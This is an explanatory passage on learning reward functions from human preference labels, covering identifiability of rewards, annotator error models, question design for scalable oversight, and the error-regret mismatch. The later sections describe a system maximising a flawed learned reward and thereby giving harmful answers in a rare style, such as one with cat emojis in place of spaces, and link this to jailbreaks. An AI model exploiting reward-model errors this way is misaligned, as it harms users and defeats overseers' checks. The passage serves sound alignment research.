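Feedback from annotators who see everything and never make a mistake can still fail to determine which action is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but if the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better.

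Suppose annotators compare outcomes and always pick the one with the higher reward. They prefer winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Their labels are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show whether the system should risk losing for a chance to win or take the safe outcome.

Mistakes would help here if they followed the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator would then pick the safe outcome over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win was worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it was worth 11. As with repeated comparisons, we could infer the size of the preference from the error rate, but measuring rates this low would take a very large number of labels.

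A second problem remains even with such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues' method compares clips by adding up the rewards within each one, so adding the same amount to every step's reward leaves comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward means it gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

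Knox and colleagues propose a different error model, in which annotators judge how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones. An annotator who judges this way prefers the risky action when the win is worth 11, even in a clip where it happened to lose, and the safe action when the win is worth 9. They prove that unlimited labels of this kind always identify the best behaviour. The proof assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, which is least likely on tasks where people most need help.

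To see which model describes people better, they collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about clips of a delivery van on a small grid. Their model predicted these choices better, with an average penalty of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the model that adds up rewards and 0.69 for guessing. It also led to near-optimal driving more often with few labels, though both models did well with many. The participants had learned the dollar value of each outcome and practised driving the van beforehand, so they were better prepared than most annotators. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to comparisons with four possible answers.

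### Asking a different kind of question

Both examples become easy if someone asks the right question. In the risky choice, developers could ask the annotator which action they would take before knowing the outcome. Developers could learn from one correct answer whether the win is large enough to justify the risk.

In the three-action example, developers could show the annotator a complete record of a next to b. Under the true rewards, the annotator would pick b 73% of the time, and the majority of 25 such labels would favour b more than 99% of the time. If the rewards were 4, 0 and −4, the annotator would pick a 98% of the time. Once b is known to be better than a, every function left in the feasible set makes c the best action, and the worst-case regret drops to zero. Complete records take longer to check, but a few of them can rule out reward functions that no number of quicker labels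 could.

Partial evidence can be enough to identify the rewards if it varies. Suppose the log also shows how long a task took, and annotators who see a long run think a is 80% likely. They would prefer this trace to b 35% of the time under the true rewards and 92% under the alternative. Lang and colleagues give a similar example in which two hidden events look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time, which is enough to identify the rewards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the annotator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate all the features that matter.

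Seeing more doesn't always help annotators. Lang and Forré point out that someone can read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Annotators may also misjudge what will happen later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences so that annotators can judge with hindsight, but this method works only as well as the simulation.

Developers can also use the remaining candidates to choose the next question. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) keep a region of reward functions that fit every answer so far and choose comparisons that shrink it. Their method assumes the person has a consistent ranking, so it would not resolve a genuine preference cycle.

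### Small average errors and large regret

Even when labels could identify the reward function, a trained reward model only approximates it. Developers usually check that its average error is small. This check is a kind of error allowance, and it accepts any reward function that is wrong only on rare responses.

Suppose refusing a dangerous request is worth 1, and a harmful answer in an unusual style is worth 0. Harmful answers in this style make up one in 1,000 training responses. A reward model that scores them 1.1 but is right about everything else has an average error of only 0.0011. A system that maximises the learned reward will give a harmful answer in this style every time, which is the worst result possible. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Their example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji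 in place of every space.

They prove that a low enough average error does rule out large regret, provided the training data include every possible action. For a single choice with no later consequences, it is enough that the average error ε, as a share of the range of true rewards, satisfies

$$\varepsilon < \frac{D_{\min}\, L}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where D<sub>min</sub> is the share of the data taken up by the rarest action and L is the largest acceptable regret, as a share of the worst possible. If the rarest action makes up one in 1,000 examples and the developers will accept half the maximum regret, the error must be below 0.00035. A language model can produce so many different responses that the rarest ones have almost no probability, and the required error becomes too small to reach.

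Collecting different data may not solve this. Suppose developers accept an average error of 1% and there are 100 harmful styles that don't overlap. At least one style must make up 1% of the data or less, whatever data the developers collect. A reward model can be badly wrong about that style and still stay within the 1% limit. Fluri and colleagues prove that in such cases no set of training data is safe by their definition.

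Language-model training usually penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, but this doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a harmful response has a starting probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it 2 points above every other response. With a reward weight of β = 10 in the formula for penalised training, its probability rises to 99.8%. The mistake would hardly affect the reward model's measured error, because the response would almost never appear in the comparisons. When the starting model seldom gives harmful answers, there are therefore few chances to correct the reward model's scores for them.

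These are worst-case results. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model would pass the check, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may help explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its training, but they haven't shown that it does. They also note that neural networks usually do better than the worst case. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in ordinary English may well penalise harmful answers that contain cat emojis too. The labels provide almost no information about such answers, so whether the network penalises them depends on its inductive bias.
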